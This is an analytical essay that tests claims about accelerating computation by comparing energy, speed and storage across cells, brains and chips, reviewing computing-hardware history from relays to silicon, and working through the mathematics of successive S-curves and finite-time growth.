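Kempes and colleagues compare the energy cells use for an operation with the minimum that physics allows. Their main example is translation, in which a molecular machine called a ribosome builds a protein by following the instructions in a gene, adding one amino acid at a time to a growing chain. There are 20 kinds of amino acid, so the process is a bit like typing a fixed text in a 20-letter alphabet. An average protein has about 325 amino acids.

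The theoretical minimum comes from a general form of the Landauer limit. For one erased bit, that limit is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature, or 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules at about room temperature. If all 20 amino acids are equally common in the cell, putting the right one in place costs at least

kT ln 20 = 1.24 × 10⁻²⁰ joules

A real cell uses four molecules of its chemical fuel, ATP, to add each amino acid to a protein. Two power the amino acid's attachment to a carrier molecule, and the other two power its joining to the chain. Together they supply 3.17 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, about 26 times the minimum. Copying DNA is less efficient. It uses 12 ATP per chemical letter, or 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, which is 165 times its minimum.

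These ratios depend on what the minimum includes. The simple calculation leaves out the energy needed to gather loose molecules from all over the cell and line them up. Kempes and colleagues partly included this energy by treating every amino acid as distinguishable. That made the minimum 1.6 times as large, and translation then used about 16 times the minimum. So cells are, if anything, closer to the limit than the first figure suggests.

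Translation is also a good test of whether efficiency kept improving. In the smallest bacteria, most translation goes into replacing damaged proteins, so each useful amino acid takes over ten times as much energy as in the largest ones. Larger bacteria have proportionally less to repair, and the energy they use per amino acid approaches what the ribosome itself needs. Yeast and mammal cells use almost exactly as much as the largest bacteria. So after an early gain, translation became no more efficient during the more than a billion years in which cells with nuclei, then animals and brains, evolved.

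Copying a gene takes more energy and matter in a human cell than in a bacterium. A formula that Kempes and colleagues take from earlier research gives about 2,800 genes for a bacterial genome of 4.1 million base pairs (the paired letters of DNA), or some 1,500 pairs per gene. Chaisson puts the human genome at 3.2 billion pairs and about 22,300 genes, or over 140,000 pairs per gene. Each pair takes the same energy and matter to copy, so a human cell uses about a hundred times as much per gene as the bacterium. Some of the extra DNA helps to switch genes on and off, so not all of this is waste.

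### Cell, brain and chip

The brain is the hardest of the three to measure. Kempes and colleagues cite an estimate that synapses, the junctions where neurons pass on signals, use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the Landauer limit. If the comparison is per bit, that is 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ to 3 × 10⁻¹³ joules. The range is wide because nobody knows exactly what a neuron computes. The 2017 news release *The astonishing efficiency of life* lists the efficiency of thought among the questions for further research.

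Estimates for the whole brain fall within the same range. Moravec estimated that matching the brain would take 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second, and Kurzweil put its capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. At the brain's 20 watts, these estimates work out to 5 trillion instructions and 1,000 trillion calculations per joule.

For machines, Nvidia's specification for the B200 chip lists about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about 9 × 10¹⁵ on 4-bit numbers, which are less precise but need less circuitry. The table divides these rates by the chip's maximum power of 1,000 watts.

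| Substrate | Operation counted | Joules per operation | Operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell | Adding one amino acid to a protein | 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Brain | Processing one bit at a synapse | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ to 3 × 10⁻¹³ | 3 × 10¹² to 3 × 10¹⁵ |
| B200 chip | One 16-bit floating-point operation | 4.4 × 10⁻¹³ | 2.25 × 10¹² |
| B200 chip | One 4-bit floating-point operation | 1.1 × 10⁻¹³ | 9 × 10¹² |

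The efficiency claim requires the energy per operation to fall at every step. It rises at least 900-fold from cell to brain, even on the lowest estimate for the brain. Whether it rises or falls from brain to chip is uncertain. The chip's 16-bit operations use slightly more energy than the highest estimate for a synapse, while its 4-bit operations are within the brain's range. But a single multiplication involves many steps on individual bits, so counting each of those steps as an operation would make the chip look more efficient.

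Brain and chip can be compared in nearly the same unit, signals per joule. Thagard puts the brain's synapses at about 860 trillion. If each passed on one signal per second, a rough average, the brain would handle about 43 trillion signals per joule. IBM rates its TrueNorth chip at 46 billion signals per second per watt, or 46 billion per joule. (Thagard gives this figure for the whole chip, not for each watt.) The brain is therefore about 930 times as efficient by this measure, though TrueNorth dates from 2014 and its successors may well have closed some of the gap.

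Kempes and colleagues also compared cells with the best supercomputers of their time, which they put at 5.27 × 10⁻¹³ joules per bit operation. They describe this as about five orders of magnitude worse than translation, but their numbers give a factor of 1.7 million, or slightly more than six orders of magnitude.

Smart could fairly reply that these operations are not equivalent, since a ribosome copies an existing text, whereas a brain recognises faces and a chip can run almost any program. But this does not easily close the energy gap between cell and chip. Even if one 16-bit multiplication were worth a thousand ribosome steps, which would use 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules, the chip would still use about 1,400 times as much energy. The reply works better if systems are judged by what they achieve as a whole, such as solving a new problem. The efficiency claim would then be about energy per problem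 solved, and it would need a measure of problem-solving that applies to both bacteria and brains, which neither Smart nor Kurzweil has.

Kempes and colleagues give a reason to expect computation at higher levels of biology to use more energy. Biological computation is nested, so a neuron has to make proteins like any other cell and also send signals. The energy needed for thinking therefore includes the energy needed to keep cells alive. This explains why brains might use more energy per operation than ribosomes, though it does not apply to chips.

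### Speed, matter and storage

Smart's strongest evidence is the speed of travelling signals. A small molecule would take more than ten years to diffuse one metre through water, while a fast nerve fibre carries a signal that far in about a hundredth of a second. Electronic signals travel at roughly 200 million metres per second, about two million times as fast as signals in that fibre. Smart's factor of ten million fits slower fibres, which carry signals at about 20 metres per second.

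The speed of operations at a single place did not rise with every step. A bacterial ribosome adds up to about 20 amino acids per second, and the enzyme that copies bacterial DNA adds about 1,000 letters per second. Neurons evolved much later than that enzyme, but a neuron rarely sends more than a few hundred signals per second. A modern chip's clock ticks billions of times per second, and electronics is clearly the fastest substrate on both counts.

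Kempes and colleagues measure how much matter computation needs in operations per gram per second, using a recently proposed unit called the Oklo. They count each amino acid added as an operation. Most bacteria fall within a factor of ten of each other. Yeast performs about ten times as many operations per gram as an average bacterium, but mammal cells perform about as many as bacteria.

A rough comparison using textbook values for bacteria puts cells ahead of both brains and chips in operations per gram per second. A bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram and has some 20,000 ribosomes, so a gram of bacteria could add about 4 × 10¹⁷ amino acids per second. Kurzweil's estimate for the brain comes to 1.4 × 10¹³ calculations per gram per second. The B200's 16-bit rate comes to about 7 × 10¹⁴ per gram of processor silicon, but this leaves out the memory, the circuit board and the cooling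 system, while the brain's weight includes its blood supply. Counting a kilogram or two of supporting hardware would put the chip below the brain.

DNA's lead is even larger in storage. Each base pair holds two bits and weighs about 10⁻²¹ grams, so a gram of DNA could hold roughly 230 million terabytes. A one-terabyte memory card the size of a fingernail weighs about a quarter of a gram, so it stores four terabytes per gram, nearly 60 million times less. The figure for DNA excludes the equipment for reading it, but a whole bacterium, with its ribosomes and copying enzymes, still stores about a million terabytes per gram. This counts every copy of the genome separately, though, and a gram of one species contains a trillion nearly identical copies.

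The stages in between stored less information per gram. If each of the brain's synapses stores about five bits, the brain holds about 0.4 terabytes per gram, a tenth as much as the memory card. A printed page with 3,000 characters weighs about five grams, so writing holds only about 600 bytes per gram, hundreds of millions of times less than the brain. Writing was valuable because it outlived the writer and could be passed among many people, not because it saved matter.

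### Choosing the leading edge

Smart claims only that the most complex systems of each era, which he calls the leading edge, use fewer resources. But a researcher choosing which systems belong to the leading edge may already know that computers came last, and can then easily pick out a line of ancestors that leads to them and treat everything else as a side branch.

The choice of measure matters because different measures rank different systems first. Ribosomes use the least energy per operation in the comparison above, DNA has the densest storage, and electronics is fastest. Among whole machines, jet aircraft have the highest energy flow per unit mass, which Chaisson puts at about 3,000 watts per kilogram, over a hundred times the figure for a laptop, even though they are not the most advanced information processors.

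In his chapter in the 2009 NASA volume, Smart called human consciousness the most STEM-dense platform known, but in his 2012 paper on the transcension hypothesis he ranked electronics above it. Chips improved over those three years, but not nearly enough to explain the reversal. They had already been ahead of the brain in energy flow per gram for many years, and they were still well behind it in energy per operation. More likely, Smart gave more weight to a different measure.

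Smart could answer with the "95/5 percent rule" he proposes in his chapter in Dick and Lupisella's *Cosmos and Culture*, by which about 95% of the processes that shape a complex system are unpredictable and local, and about 5% follow a fixed course. If so, a real trend would be hard to see because so much of the evidence is noise, and exceptions such as the jet engine would not refute it. He offers the percentages tentatively and says the reasons for the rule are unclear to him. But if 95% of the evidence may be noise, a researcher has even more freedom to choose the 5% that fits, so the rule makes the selection problem worse.

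A better answer would be to define the leading edge by something other than resources, before looking at the resource figures. For instance, Smart could define it as the system with the greatest ability to learn, which would put brains ahead of bacteria and rule out jet engines. The trend would then be a real finding if it held, but for energy per operation it fails at the step from cells to brains. If he instead defines the leading edge by STEM compression, the trend is true by definition and cannot serve as evidence.

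### Old substrates beneath new ones

No substrate in the sequence before electronics has gone out of use. Bacteria still thrive, and brains consist of cells that still translate genes on ribosomes. People still talk to each other, and they design, build and repair the computers. The word "succession" suggests replacement, which happened when transistors replaced vacuum tubes inside computers but not in the longer sequence.

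Smart expects this. His chapter describes human intelligence as resting on a base of simpler and far more plentiful life, and he thinks complex systems in general need such a base. This is a good defense of the succession claim, which requires only that growth continue on a new substrate. Growth in computing clearly moved to electronics without brains disappearing.

The persistence of older systems is a bigger problem for the independence claim, because a system that depends on an older one is subject to the older one's limits as well as its own. A brain that ran on half the energy would still die if its body ran out of food. Smart writes that technology is "not yet its own autonomous substrate", which means that, for now, chips depend on the people who make them, the farms that feed those people, and the mines and power stations that supply the factories.

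## Has computing hardware moved to a new technology each time an old one stalled?

Computing hardware has more than a century of measurements, so it is the best available test of the succession claim.

Kurzweil's five paradigms differ in how they count or switch. The electromechanical machines that processed the 1890 United States census pressed pins against a punched card, and each pin that passed through a hole closed a circuit and moved a dial forward by one. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, reports that such a machine processed 10,491 cards in five and a half hours in an 1889 government test, or about one card every two seconds. A relay is a switch in which an electromagnet moves a metal contact. In a vacuum tube, which has no moving parts, a heated wire releases electrons into a vacuum, and the voltage on a metal grid lets them through or holds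 them back. A transistor controls the current inside a solid crystal. An integrated circuit is a single chip containing many transistors and their wiring.

Only two of the four changes, from relays to tubes and from tubes to transistors, replaced the physical process that does the switching. The other two did not, because a relay is an electromechanical device and an integrated circuit still switches current with transistors. If we count two past successes instead of four, Laplace's rule lowers the probability that the next change succeeds from 5 in 6 to 3 in 4, and the probability that the next five all succeed from 1 in 2 to 3 in 8.

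### How Moravec and Nordhaus built their charts

To put a mechanical calculator and a laptop on one chart, a researcher needs a common unit. Moravec used the amount of information that a machine delivers per second:

computing power = [6 + log₂(memory) + (word length)/2] ÷ [(7 × addition time + multiplication time)/8]

The top line is a rough count of the bits in an instruction and its data. A "word" is the group of bits the machine handles at once. The bottom line is the average time per operation, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. These figures exist for nearly every computer since 1940, and Moravec could estimate them for many older calculators and for a person with a pencil.

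Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, collected data on 253 devices, from pencil and paper to the personal computers of 2006. He measured the earliest machines by their addition times, mid-century computers by formulas like Moravec's, and recent ones by standard test programs. He linked the results into one index, on which a person calculating by hand scores one. That person adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. His cost figures include running costs and the price of the machine spread over its life.

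Chaining different measures could have produced a large error over a trillionfold range, so Nordhaus checked the index by directly testing additions and multiplications on a 1.7 GHz Dell computer. In that test, the Dell was 4.7 × 10¹¹ times as powerful as a person, compared with 4.1 × 10¹¹ in the index.

From 1850 to 2006, the cost of a computation fell by a factor of about seven trillion after inflation. Almost all the fall came after a sharp break in the trend, which Nordhaus dates to about 1944 using a statistical test. The table gives his rates for each period. They are logarithmic, so a rate of 69% a year means the cost halves every year.

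| Period | Fall in cost per computation, per year | Time for cost to halve | Main technology in new machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | Over a century | Mechanical and electromechanical |
| 1945–1955 | 45% | 1.5 years | Vacuum tubes |
| 1955–1965 | 43% | 1.6 years | Tubes, then separate transistors |
| 1965–1975 | 36% | 1.9 years | Transistors, then integrated circuits |
| 1975–1985 | 22% | 3.2 years | Integrated circuits |
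| 1985–1995 | 74% | 0.9 years | Integrated circuits |
| 1995–2006 | 61% | 1.1 years | Integrated circuits |

The pre-war figure is too small to distinguish from zero. By Nordhaus's other measures, computing improved by around 3% a year before the 1940s, close to the average for the whole economy. The best machines were only 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, an abacus champion averaged 75 seconds on sums that took the US Army's most expert electric calculator operator an average of 120 seconds.

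Mechanical calculation had more or less stalled for decades before anything replaced it, even though telegraph engineers had used relays since the nineteenth century and radio engineers had used vacuum tubes since the early twentieth. This is evidence against the strict claim that a new substrate takes over whenever an old one reaches its limit, but it is consistent with the looser claim that a successor eventually appears.

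Kurzweil's chart has speed per dollar doubling every three years from 1910 to 1950, which would be a ten-thousandfold gain. But that period includes a late jump from the first electronic computers, which raises the average for the slow decades before them. The early data are also sparse. Nordhaus found only 12 technologies from before 1940 with price and performance figures he considered reasonably reliable.

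The later rows fit poorly with the idea that growth slows as a paradigm ages and picks up when a new one arrives. The slowest decade of the electronic era, 1975 to 1985, came when integrated circuits were fairly new, and growth then more than tripled without a change of substrate. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown. Part of it may come from the choice of machines, since the typical memory in his sample shrank in the 1980s, probably because the sample now included small personal computers as well as mainframes.

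### Faster than exponential

In 2006, Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee tracked three functions, the storage, transmission and processing of information, across whatever technologies performed them. Storage, for instance, went from punched cards to magnetic tape, magnetic disks and optical disks. They measured each function by performance and by performance per unit of cost, giving six series, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each. They concluded that all six had grown roughly exponentially. Performance kept rising through several changes of technology in storage and transmission as well as in processing, which supports the succession claim.

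Their straight lines assumed a constant growth rate. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested that assumption on the same data, most of which go back to the nineteenth century. They kept only the machines that set a record in their time and fitted this curve to performance y in year t:

y(t) = [1 + λ(α + βt)]^(1/λ)

As λ approaches zero, the formula turns into the ordinary exponential e^(α + βt). If λ is negative, growth is faster than exponential. Differentiating shows why:

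relative growth rate = β / [1 + λ(α + βt)]

If λ is negative, the denominator shrinks steadily, so the doubling time falls at a constant rate and reaches zero at a definite date. The method also allowed for the tendency of machines from neighbouring years to lie on the same side of the trend. λ was negative and statistically significant in all six series, so Nagy and colleagues rejected the simple exponential.

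This supports Kurzweil's observation that the growth rate rose, but it does not establish his double exponential. The team also tried that curve and two ordinary exponentials joined at a break. On a standard score that penalises extra parameters, the joined exponentials did better than the formula above in five of the six series, while the double exponential did worse than the formula in four. The differences were too small to decide between the curves. A single sudden speed-up in the 1940s, such as Nordhaus found, looks much like a growth rate that rises continuously.

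The curve with a negative λ cannot hold for ever, since performance would become infinite on a particular date. Nagy and colleagues infer from this that the trend must break down at some point, but their estimates of the date are too uncertain to be useful. Their data also stop in the early 2000s, before most of the slowdown in silicon. Because a series of records cannot fall, a stalled technology appears on the chart only as a gap before the next record. This kind of evidence can show that growth resumed but reveals little about why.

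### Did tubes and relays reach their limits?

Kurzweil says transistors replaced tubes because tubes could not shrink any further. Data from *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* (Koomey, Berard and colleagues, 2011) can help check this. The paper combines Nordhaus's performance figures with each machine's measured power use at full load to calculate computations per kilowatt-hour. For computers that ran mainly on tubes, this figure doubled every 1.35 years from 1946 to 1958, growing nearly 500-fold in 12 years. That was faster than the average for the following half-century.

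Tube computers were therefore still improving quickly when transistors displaced them. Individual tubes may well have been close to their smallest practical size, as Kurzweil says, but the computers could still improve because lower currents and better circuits also contributed to the gains. Transistors replaced tubes because they were already better. Around 1960, when both kinds of machine were on the market, computers' power use varied by a factor of about 100.

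The earlier change from relays to tubes followed the same pattern. ENIAC, an electronic computer that the US War Department announced in 1946, was about a thousand times as fast as the relay machines before it. The relay computers in Nordhaus's data date only from 1939 to 1944, hardly long enough for an S-curve to level off. Relays had a low speed limit because their contacts have to move, but tubes passed that limit before anyone had spent long working against it. Integrated circuits also arrived while separate transistors were still improving. Their advantage was that nobody had to wire thousands of transistors together by hand.

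Kurzweil could reply that this supports his law even more strongly, since competition produced the successor early. That is a fair reading, and the record does support the claim that better substrates displace worse ones. But because successors came early, the record contains hardly any examples of the harder case, in which a technology can't be improved much further and nothing better is on sale. The closest example is mechanical calculation before the war, where the wait for a successor lasted decades.

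### Sixty years of silicon

The last change of technology on Kurzweil's chart took place in the 1960s. On a logarithmic scale, about two thirds of the fall in the cost of computing between pencil-and-paper calculation and the computers of 2006 came after that decade, nearly all of it on silicon chips. Much of the evidence for accelerating returns in computing therefore shows how far engineers can improve a single substrate.

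Moore's law describes the first part of that improvement. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, looked at how many components a chip should carry to minimize the cost of each one. Adding components spreads the cost of the chip over more of them, but it also raises the chance that a defect will ruin the chip, so the cost per component is lowest at some number in between. Moore observed that this number was doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed his forecast to a doubling every two years. Koomey and colleagues add that the trend was partly self-fulfilling, because chipmakers used it as a target.

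The first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and Intel's Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000, according to *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age*. The count doubled every two years. Nvidia's 2024 AI chip, the B200, consists of two pieces of silicon with 104 billion transistors each. The count per piece has doubled every 2.1 years since the Pentium 4, so Moore's law has barely slowed by this measure. But each piece is nearly four times the size of the Pentium 4, and the number of transistors per square millimetre has doubled only about every two and a half years.

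For a long time, smaller transistors were also faster and used less energy. In 1974, Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM explained why by working out what happens when engineers divide every dimension of a transistor, and its operating voltage, by the same factor κ. The energy a transistor uses each time it switches is proportional to CV², where V is the voltage and C is the capacitance, the charge stored per volt.

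- C falls by a factor of κ and V² by κ², so the energy per switch falls by κ³.
- The transistor switches κ times as fast, so its power falls by κ².
- Its area also falls by κ², so the chip's power per square millimetre stays the same.

Under Dennard scaling, halving a transistor's area means dividing its dimensions and voltage by a factor κ of about 1.4. Each generation of chips could then hold twice as many transistors in the same space, run 40% faster and draw no more power, while the energy per switch fell by a factor of 2.8. With a new generation every two years, operations per joule would double every 16 months.

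It ended around 2005 because the voltage could not keep falling. A transistor that is off still leaks a little current, because some electrons have enough heat energy to cross the barrier meant to stop them. At room temperature, lowering that barrier by 60 millivolts lets at least ten times as many through. Chip designers therefore had to hold the voltage at around one volt. With the voltage fixed, each generation of smaller transistors cut the energy per switch by a factor of only 1.4, and chips that also ran faster would have overheated. Clock speeds stayed at a few billion ticks per second, and manufacturers began to put several processors on each chip.

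The 60-millivolt figure depends on temperature, so it applies to any ordinary transistor that works by raising and lowering a barrier, whether it is made of silicon or carbon nanotubes. A limit common to many substrates has therefore already slowed computing, which is evidence against the strong form of the independence claim. Some unconventional switches can avoid this limit, however.

It was also the clearest stall of the electronic era, which makes it a direct test of the succession claim. Twenty years later, no new substrate has replaced silicon. Engineers have kept growth going by making silicon chips more parallel and more specialised.

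### Operations per joule

The record of computing's energy efficiency, now known as Koomey's law, is the best evidence for the efficiency claim because it uses the same unit for hardware from vacuum tubes to silicon chips. Computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009. For personal computers alone, they doubled every 1.52 years from 1975 to 2009.

Writing in Electronic Design in 2016, Jonathan Koomey and Samuel Naffziger found that computers' efficiency at full load had improved about ten-billion-fold by 2000, but had since doubled only about every 2.6 years. They describe this as a drop from a 100-fold gain per decade to a 16-fold gain. Those figures are based on doubling times rounded to 1.5 and 2.5 years, and the unrounded times give about 83-fold and 14-fold. Servers improved slightly more slowly, doubling in efficiency every 2.9 years between 2009 and 2016.

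Efficiency in ordinary use held up better. Most computers work at full speed only 1 or 2% of the time, so designers saved a lot of energy by switching off idle parts. The efficiency of AMD's notebook chips in ordinary use doubled every 1.7 years from 2008 to 2016. But these savings are limited to the energy computers use while idle. Koomey and Naffziger expected the gains to fade once active computing again used most of the energy, because the energy needed for active computing depends on the transistors.

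AI chips mostly run under heavy load, so peak efficiency matters more for them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, put the doubling time for the efficiency of leading chips at two years in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). Its *AI energy use* page, which has entries up to September 2026, gives the same rate of roughly 40% a year. At that rate, efficiency rises 29-fold per decade, which is faster than the general trend after 2000 but much slower than the one before it.

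Several kinds of improvement contribute to this, and some can last longer than others. The table shows Nvidia's peak ratings for three recent chips divided by their maximum power. Each operation is one multiplication or addition of 16-bit or 4-bit numbers.

| Chip | Year | 16-bit operations per joule | 4-bit operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2022 | 1.4 trillion | No 4-bit arithmetic |
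| B200 | 2024 | 2.25 trillion | 9 trillion |
| Blackwell Ultra | 2025 | About 1.8 trillion | About 10.7 trillion |

The B200 performs four times as many operations per joule on 4-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, using the same transistors. If efficiency improved by 40% a year, a fourfold gain would take about four years. The Blackwell Ultra is faster still on 4-bit numbers but no more efficient on 16-bit numbers, because its maximum power rose to 1,400 watts. The H100's shortest number format has 8 bits and gives about 2.8 trillion operations per joule. Between 2022 and 2025, efficiency rose nearly fourfold when each chip is measured in its shortest format, but by less than 30% in the 16-bit format.

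Short numbers are good enough for running many AI models, so using them brings a real saving. The saving can't keep growing for long, though, because the length of a 4-bit number can be halved only twice before it reaches a single bit.

Specialised circuits are another source of gains. The H100's tensor cores, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, do 16-bit arithmetic about seven times as fast as its general-purpose circuits. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* reports that the speed of AI hardware at 16 bits grows by 36% a year, and that shorter number formats and tensor cores add further improvements. Rahman attributes the growth to specialised design as well as to better manufacturing and higher transistor counts, so even the 16-bit trend does not measure the gains from transistors alone.

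Manufacturers' figures are a better guide to the transistors themselves. TSMC, which makes Nvidia's processors, says its 2-nanometre process uses 25 to 30% less power than its 3-nanometre process at the same speed. These names no longer refer to the size of any part of the transistor. TSMC began volume production with the 3-nanometre process in late 2022 and with the 2-nanometre process about three years later, in late 2025. At that pace, operations per joule would double roughly every six years from better transistors alone.

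Silicon is still improving and has some way to go before it reaches the physical minimum, but the growth of computing now relies more on adding hardware. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the combined computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If energy efficiency improves by 40% a year, the chips sold in each quarter need nearly 80% more electrical power than those sold a year earlier.

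### The sixth paradigm

In 2001 Kurzweil thought it "obvious" that three-dimensional circuits would come after Moore's law. His leading candidate was the carbon nanotube, a rolled-up sheet of carbon atoms, and he estimated that a cubic inch of nanotube circuitry would be a million times as powerful as a human brain. He also listed optical, DNA and quantum computing. Kurzweil (2007) told an audience that a nanotube-based circuit was due on the market the next year.

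Kurzweil was right that memory would be built in three dimensions. The fast memory in AI chips is a stack of about a dozen silicon chips with vertical wires running through them, and the flash memory in phones can have more than 300 layers of cells. He was also right about parallelism. In *The Singularity*, an interview from about the same time as the 2001 essay, he expected computers to become massively parallel and to use models inspired by the brain within 15 or 20 years. This fairly accurately describes the chips that now train neural networks.

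But these stacks are made of silicon, so they extend the fifth paradigm more than they start a sixth. Heat has also kept processors mostly flat. Ten stacked layers of active transistors produce ten times the heat of one layer, under the same top surface. Stacking saves some energy by shortening the wires between memory and processor, but it mainly increases density, and a denser chip still needs more efficient switches to avoid overheating.

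Nanotubes have made much less progress. In 2019 researchers at MIT demonstrated a working 16-bit processor with over 14,000 nanotube transistors, comparable to a silicon chip from the mid-1970s. The B200 has 208 billion transistors, or about 24 doublings more. Nanotube chips are hard to manufacture because some nanotubes come out metallic and can't be switched off, and because engineers have to place billions of them accurately. Nanotubes may eventually succeed, but computer makers still cannot buy a nanotube processor that competes with silicon, nearly two decades after the date Kurzweil gave for the first commercial circuit.

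Photonic chips, which compute with light, are closer to practical use. In 2025 the company Lightmatter described in *Nature* a photonic processor that ran standard AI models at 65.5 trillion operations per second on about 80 watts. That is roughly 0.8 trillion operations per joule in a 16-bit format, a little over half of the H100's figure. It is hard for photonic chips to compete with electronic ones because light's wavelength is hundreds of nanometres even inside silicon, so optical parts have to be far larger than transistors. Light beams also pass through each other without effect, so the processor has to turn signals back into electricity for many steps. Light is much better at carrying data between chips, where chipmakers are adopting it first.

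Superconducting chips use metals that lose all electrical resistance near absolute zero. Their switches are fast and need very little energy, but typical designs have to stay at about 4 kelvin. Even a perfect refrigerator in a room at 300 kelvin has to do (300 − 4)/4 = 74 joules of work for every joule of heat removed, and real ones need several hundred. A superconducting switch therefore has to be hundreds of times as efficient as a transistor to match it once cooling is included. The circuits also have few switches. A processor that researchers at Yokohama National University demonstrated around 2020 had about 20,000.

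Quantum computers offer large speed-ups only for certain problems, such as simulating molecules, so they would work alongside ordinary processors, which would still do most computing. DNA stores data very densely, but its chemical reactions are far too slow for a general-purpose computer.

Kurzweil's list of candidate technologies is good evidence that research has not run out of ideas, but it is weaker evidence that one of them will succeed than it seems, because most of the many past candidates failed. IBM worked on superconducting computers for well over a decade and gave up in 1983, when silicon was improving too fast for the new technology to catch up. Seymour Cray, the best-known designer of supercomputers, built the Cray-3 out of gallium arsenide, a faster material than silicon. His company delivered a single machine and went bankrupt in 1995. A chart of 49 famous computers leaves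 out failures like these, so it makes the move from one technology to the next look more reliable than it was.

Silicon's slowdown removes one of the obstacles that stopped IBM, since a new technology no longer has to compete with chips that double in efficiency every year and a half. This is the best argument for expecting a successor eventually. A successor would still have to beat chips with hundreds of billions of transistors, whereas the transistor of 1960 had to beat only a few thousand vacuum tubes.

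## Do successive S-curves add up to growth without a ceiling?

Even if the succession claim is true, so that a new technology eventually replaces silicon and each of its successors, computing may not grow without limit. Whether it does depends on how much each new technology adds and how long that takes.

### Working out the envelope

Let each new technology raise the ceiling by a factor g and last for a time T. After n technologies, computing stands at gⁿ times its starting level and nT years have passed. Since n = t/T,

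level at time t = g^(t/T) = e^((ln g / T)·t)

If each technology multiplies performance by a factor g and lasts T years before the next replaces it, performance grows exponentially at an average rate of ln(g)/T. With a hundredfold gain every 20 years, the rate is 0.23 per year and performance doubles about every three years. The individual S-curves make growth uneven, but the overall trend stays exponential as long as g and T stay the same.

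Now let each technology last half as long as the one before, starting at 20 years. The times 20, 10, 5, 2.5 and so on add up to 40, so infinitely many jumps fit into 40 years. After n jumps, 40/2ⁿ years remain, which gives

level at time t = (40 / (40 − t))^(log₂ g)

If each technology brings a hundredfold gain, the level reaches 100 in year 20, 10,000 in year 30 and infinity in year 40. No real process could follow this curve to the end, because the thirtieth technology would last about one second.

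Gains can also shrink. Let them be 100, 10, √10 and so on, each the square root of the one before, with 20 years for each technology. As powers of ten, the gains are 2, 1, ½, ¼ and so on, which add up to 4. The total therefore never exceeds 10⁴, or 10,000-fold, although a better technology always comes along. The envelope is

level at time t = 10^(4(1 − 2^(−t/20)))

This is itself an S-curve, of a type called a Gompertz curve. It is steepest after about 64 years, at 37% of its ceiling.

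| Gain from each technology | Time each one lasts | Envelope |
|---|---|---|
| Always 100 | Always 20 years | Exponential, doubling every 3 years |
| Always 100 | 20, 10, 5, … years | Infinite in year 40 |
| Always 100 | 20, 40, 80, … years | No ceiling, but slower than exponential |
| 2, 3/2, 4/3, … | Always 20 years | No ceiling, but only linear growth |
| 100, 10, √10, … | Always 20 years | S-curve with a ceiling of 10,000 |
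| 100, 10, √10, … | 20, 10, 5, … years | Gets to the ceiling of 10,000 by year 40 |

The succession claim holds in every row, and so does the efficiency claim if the level stands for operations per joule. The strong form of the independence claim fails in the last two rows, where the logarithms of the gains add up to a finite total.

The table also assumes that each technology has its own ceiling, but they may all draw on one supply of energy. If computing starts by using 1 megawatt of a 1,000-megawatt supply, and each new technology raises both power use and efficiency tenfold, computing uses the whole supply after three technologies. From then on only efficiency can rise, so g falls from 100 to 10 and the doubling time lengthens from three years to six. Growth across the first three technologies would be perfectly exponential, so a chart of it would show no sign of the coming slowdown.

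Whether successive S-curves add up to growth without a ceiling therefore depends on how g and T change, and on whether all the substrates share a resource.

### Which growth equations reach infinity

In these examples someone chose g and T, but in Kurzweil's theory they come from feedback, since better computers help people build the next ones. Toby Ord, who works on AI governance at Oxford, derives the effects of different strengths of feedback in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He is interested in AI systems that help design better ones, but the mathematics applies to any process that speeds itself up.

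Let A be the capability of the system, and let it grow at a rate that depends on its present level:

dA/dt = f(A)

A small gain dA then takes a time dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If this total is finite, A becomes infinite at date t*; otherwise A stays finite at every date, however fast it grows.

| Growth rate f(A) | How A grows | Infinite at a finite date? |
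|---|---|---|
| Constant | In a straight line | No |
| √A | As t² | No |
| A | Exponentially, as e^t | No |
| A ln A | Doubly exponentially, as e^(e^t) | No |
| A (ln A)² | As e^(1/(t* − t)) | Yes |
| A² | As 1/(t* − t) | Yes |

Economists usually write the rate at which A grows as a power of A. A power of one gives exponential growth, and any higher power makes A reach infinity at a finite date. The double exponential, which Kurzweil prefers, grows faster than an exponential but stays finite at every date, so no power of A produces it.

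The band becomes much wider once the model allows for the time each improvement takes. A chip can help design its successor only after someone has built it, so Ord replaces the smooth equation with steps. If each step adds A² and A starts at 1, the sequence runs 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806. This growth is doubly exponential, but A remains finite after any number of steps. The smooth version, dA/dt = A², starts from the same level and becomes infinite at t = 1.

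Ord proves that A becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if the times of all the steps add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. The steps must therefore get shorter, but this alone is not enough. Steps of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ years and so on keep getting shorter, but their total grows without bound, so even enormous gains at each step would not make A infinite at any finite date. This is why, in the table of envelopes, T has to shrink fast enough and g must not shrink too fast.

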